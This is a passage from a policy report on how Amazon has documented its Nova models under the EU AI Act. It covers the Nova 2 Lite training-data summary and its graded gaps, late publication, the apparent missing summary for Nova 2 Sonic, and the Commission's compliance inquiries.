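Most of the missing points concern data and computation. Amazon earned only four of the first 25 indicators, which cover its methods of acquiring data, the purpose of its synthetic data, its methods of processing data and the provider of its computing power. It did not disclose how much data or computation it used, or how long training took. When asked for the amount of data, it gave the length of input that each model accepts instead.

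This score does not show a breach of the Code. Amazon has until August 2027 to document Nova Premier. Even after that date, the Code will let Amazon withhold the amount of data, the computation and the training time from everyone except authorities. The index also covers many things the Form does not, such as the cost of the model, the water used in training and whistleblower protection.

The two also set different standards for the same information. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no point for Nova Premier's basic properties, partly because Amazon had not fully disclosed the architecture, whereas the Form calls for only a general description, such as "a transformer architecture". A high score would not prove compliance, because companies can earn points by stating that they do not do something. Amazon earned one for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government.

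Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that did not, mainly because they disclosed more about how customers may use their models. Signing is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because Amazon and the other early signatories joined by August 2025 and the researchers finished scoring before October.

The index is more relevant to the Code where it covers information that customers are entitled to. Amazon did not disclose Nova Premier's size or whether it derives from another model. On derivation, it answered that Nova models "are not disclosed to be derived from other models", which neither confirms nor denies that they are. A plain denial would have earned the point on the index. The Form does not allow such an answer. Amazon must name any general-purpose model it modified to make its own, or write "N/A", and both the AI Office and downstream providers are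 entitled to see the answer.

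## The public summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data

Amazon has published the training-data summary that the Act requires for Nova 2 Lite, but probably at least five months late and without some of the detail that the Commission's template calls for. Unlike the Model Documentation Form, the summary must be public, but only Amazon and, on request, the AI Office can check whether it is true.

### What the template requires

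Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary but does not define the phrase. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets.

The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025, and it took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers all stages of training, from pre-training to the final adjustments to a model's behaviour. A provider must give:

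- **Size:** a band for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training.
- **Private datasets:** whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders, and a general description of data from other third parties. It need not name the licensors.
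- **Crawled data:** the names of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected.
- **User data:** whether it trained on data from users of the model or of its other products.
- **Synthetic data:** whether it trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced that data.
- **Processing:** how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Under EU copyright law, rightsholders can opt out of having their work mined for data.

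The template requires much more detail on some items than on others. A model trained on 2 billion tokens of text falls in the same size band as one trained on 9 trillion, but a company that crawled 10 million domains would have to list a million of them under the 10% rule. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of that rule.

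### When the summary appeared

Amazon launched Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025 and had to publish the summary by the time it placed the model on the EU market. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) records that Amazon last updated the summary on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. That could be the date it was first published or revised.

Amazon probably first published the summary between May and July 2026. The lab found it in the AI Service Card, but AWS's web version of the card had no summary on 1 May 2026, five months after Nova 2 Lite launched. Amazon could have published an earlier version of the summary elsewhere, for instance in the PDF of the card that AWS's model card links to.

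The lab also has a separate page titled *Amazon Nova 2*, where it reports finding no summary. The page has the same launch date and model link as the lab's page on Nova 2 Lite, so it is almost certainly an outdated record of the same model. If so, the lab's earlier failure to find a summary is further evidence that Amazon published the summary late.

Other companies were late too. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries that followed the template. Many providers published theirs only around the start of enforcement.

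The Commission's promise of leniency in the first year concerned commitments under the Code. The summary is a separate duty under the Act, so the promise would not excuse a late one. Still, the AI Office has more reason to pursue missing summaries than one published before the Office could impose fines.

### How the lab graded it

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* is a running assessment of the summaries that providers have published. Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz set out the method in a peer-reviewed paper at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The lab gives each part of a summary two scores:

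- **Transparency** combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness.
- **Usefulness** combines accessibility and ease of comprehension for the people the summary is meant to serve.

On 4 August 2026, the lab gave Nova 2 Lite's summary 71.93% for transparency and 62.3% for usefulness, a C+ for each. It found that the summary mostly follows the template's structure but describes the data too generally. The lab also found gaps in seven of the eight parts, so the table shows completeness separately. The percentages in the table are rounded.

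| Part of the summary | Completeness | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 100 | 88 | 84 |
| General information | 84 | 82 | 100 |
| Public datasets | 55 | 51 | 44 |
| Private datasets | 64 | 78 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 59 | 77 | 40 |
| User data | 42 | 45 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 49 | 78 | 59 |
| Data processing | 17 | 80 | 79 |

Amazon departs most clearly from the template by not itemising the large public datasets it used. It could omit the list only if no public dataset exceeded the 3% threshold for its type of data. For text, Amazon would have needed to use at least 34 public datasets. This is possible but unlikely, since collections of web pages such as Common Crawl are usually far larger than other public sources of text.

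The section on crawled data has a similar gap. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), written three days after the lab graded Nova 2 Lite, says that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. Amazon's summary therefore appears not to list domains, which would help explain why this section scored zero for accessibility.

The user-data section scored zero for clarity and comprehension. This matters more for Amazon than for most AI companies because Amazon also runs a shop, a voice assistant and a video service. AWS's promise not to train on Bedrock customers' prompts and answers does not cover those businesses. A shopper is unlikely to find a clear answer in the summary about whether Amazon used their reviews or voice recordings.

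The data processing section has the lowest completeness score, although full marks for clarity, consistency and correctness raise its transparency score to 80. Amazon should explain in this section how it handled opt-outs and illegal content. It committed to respecting opt-outs by signing the Code's Copyright chapter, and rightsholders who have opted out need this section to learn how it does so.

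The summary does better on general information and private datasets. The template's general section covers the types of training data, which Amazon's other documents on Nova 2 Lite omit, so it is the first place for customers to look. The usefulness score for private datasets is high partly because the template requires so little. Amazon has announced a licence to train its models on New York Times content, as Stanford CRFM notes, but the template does not require Amazon to name the newspaper.

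The lab based its criteria on the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, but its grades are not legal findings, and the AI Office could weigh the same gaps differently. The lab also cannot see Amazon's training data, so a score of 100 for correctness means only that it found no fault in what Amazon wrote.

### How other providers compare

The lab has graded 64 summaries, and Nova 2 Lite's grades are better than those of most large AI developers:

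| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

None of the summaries the lab has graded from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft matches Amazon's on both measures. Among large US technology companies, only NVIDIA and Adobe did better. Amazon's summary is also relatively easy to find, because the model's reference page links to it. The lab had to follow several links to reach some others, and it found OpenAI's on a general help page about the Act.

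Pleias, a French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, build their models on openly available data, so they have less to lose than Amazon by naming their sources. Their grades show that a provider can complete the template in full, but not that Amazon could do so without losing anything.

### Nova 2 Sonic

AIAL found no summary for 46 models that appear to need one. Nova 2 Sonic is the only Amazon model among them. It reached the EU market after August 2025, so its summary was due at launch.

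The lab calls this part of its analysis preliminary, and Amazon may have published a summary that the lab missed. Nova 2 Lite's summary might also cover Nova 2 Sonic if Amazon built both models from the same pre-training run. But it would fit Nova 2 Sonic poorly, since Amazon describes that model as one for real-time conversation, while Nova 2 Lite does not accept speech. Training Nova 2 Sonic must have involved recorded or synthetic speech, which Amazon would have no reason to describe in a summary written for Nova 2 Lite.

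If no summary exists, Amazon is in breach of Article 53. That would be more serious than the gaps in Nova 2 Lite's summary, because Amazon can at least argue about how much detail a summary needs.

### Amazon's general disclosure

Amazon also publishes a training data statement, the *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, that covers all generative AI services from its cloud division, AWS. The statement does not name the law it is meant to satisfy, but it is very probably California's AB 2013, which has required developers to post information about their training data since January 2026. It covers several items the law lists, including the number of data points, personal information, "aggregate consumer information" and when collection began.

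The disclosure adds little about Nova 2 Lite. AWS writes that it "may" train on licensed, proprietary, synthetic and open-source datasets and on public content, including crawled web pages. This list is fuller than the Service Card's, which does not mention crawling or synthetic data. But "may" leaves open which sources AWS used for any particular model. AWS gives the size of its datasets as "thousands to trillions of data points", a roughly billionfold range.

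The EU summary has to describe a particular model, so the general disclosure could not replace Nova 2 Lite's summary or fill the gap for Nova 2 Sonic.

### How much detail is enough

Critics object to both the template and how providers have completed it. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed that providers give exact figures for the size and composition of their data. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomed the template's categories of data but criticised the broad size ranges. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* also called for more detail. By December 2025, Open Future was arguing in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers did not meet even this diluted standard.

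The lab's more practical complaint is that many providers say they used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every month or two, and anyone can look up which pages each one contains. But a publisher can't check whether its own articles were in the collection a provider used without knowing the version.

A recent case shows why such evidence matters. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about the chatbot's answers and the training of its underlying models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court that the questions on training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court, but a rightsholder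 suing Amazon over Nova 2 Lite could face the same difficulty. A list of crawled domains or named datasets would help overcome it.

Developers also have a legitimate interest in protecting what they have learned about choosing data. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* described the draft template as a battleground between developers' rights and rightsholders' interests. An exact breakdown of sources or a list of crawled domains would show rivals where to look for data. The Act calls for a summary, which can't reasonably be expected to identify every copyrighted work.

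Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for the template to use broad size bands and to let providers keep their licensors' names private. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out what the template requires, because the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it set those requirements. Naming a public dataset reveals little to competitors, who can download it themselves. Amazon's omission of a list of datasets is therefore harder to defend than its omission of exact quantities.

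Even a complete summary would have limits. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's contents does not create accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind it remain hidden. For example, two companies could start from the same version of Common Crawl and keep very different pages. The weak section on data processing in Nova 2 Lite's summary makes this problem worse.

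### The AI Office's inquiries

In January 2026, the Commission was already questioning whether leading AI companies met the requirement, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office would probably deal first with issues such as safety and security.

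Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission questioned developers of the most advanced models about security and asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

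Virkkunen did not name the companies, and there is no public evidence that Amazon was among them. Amazon had published Nova 2 Lite's summary by then, but it could have received a request about Nova 2 Sonic if that model had no summary. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply.
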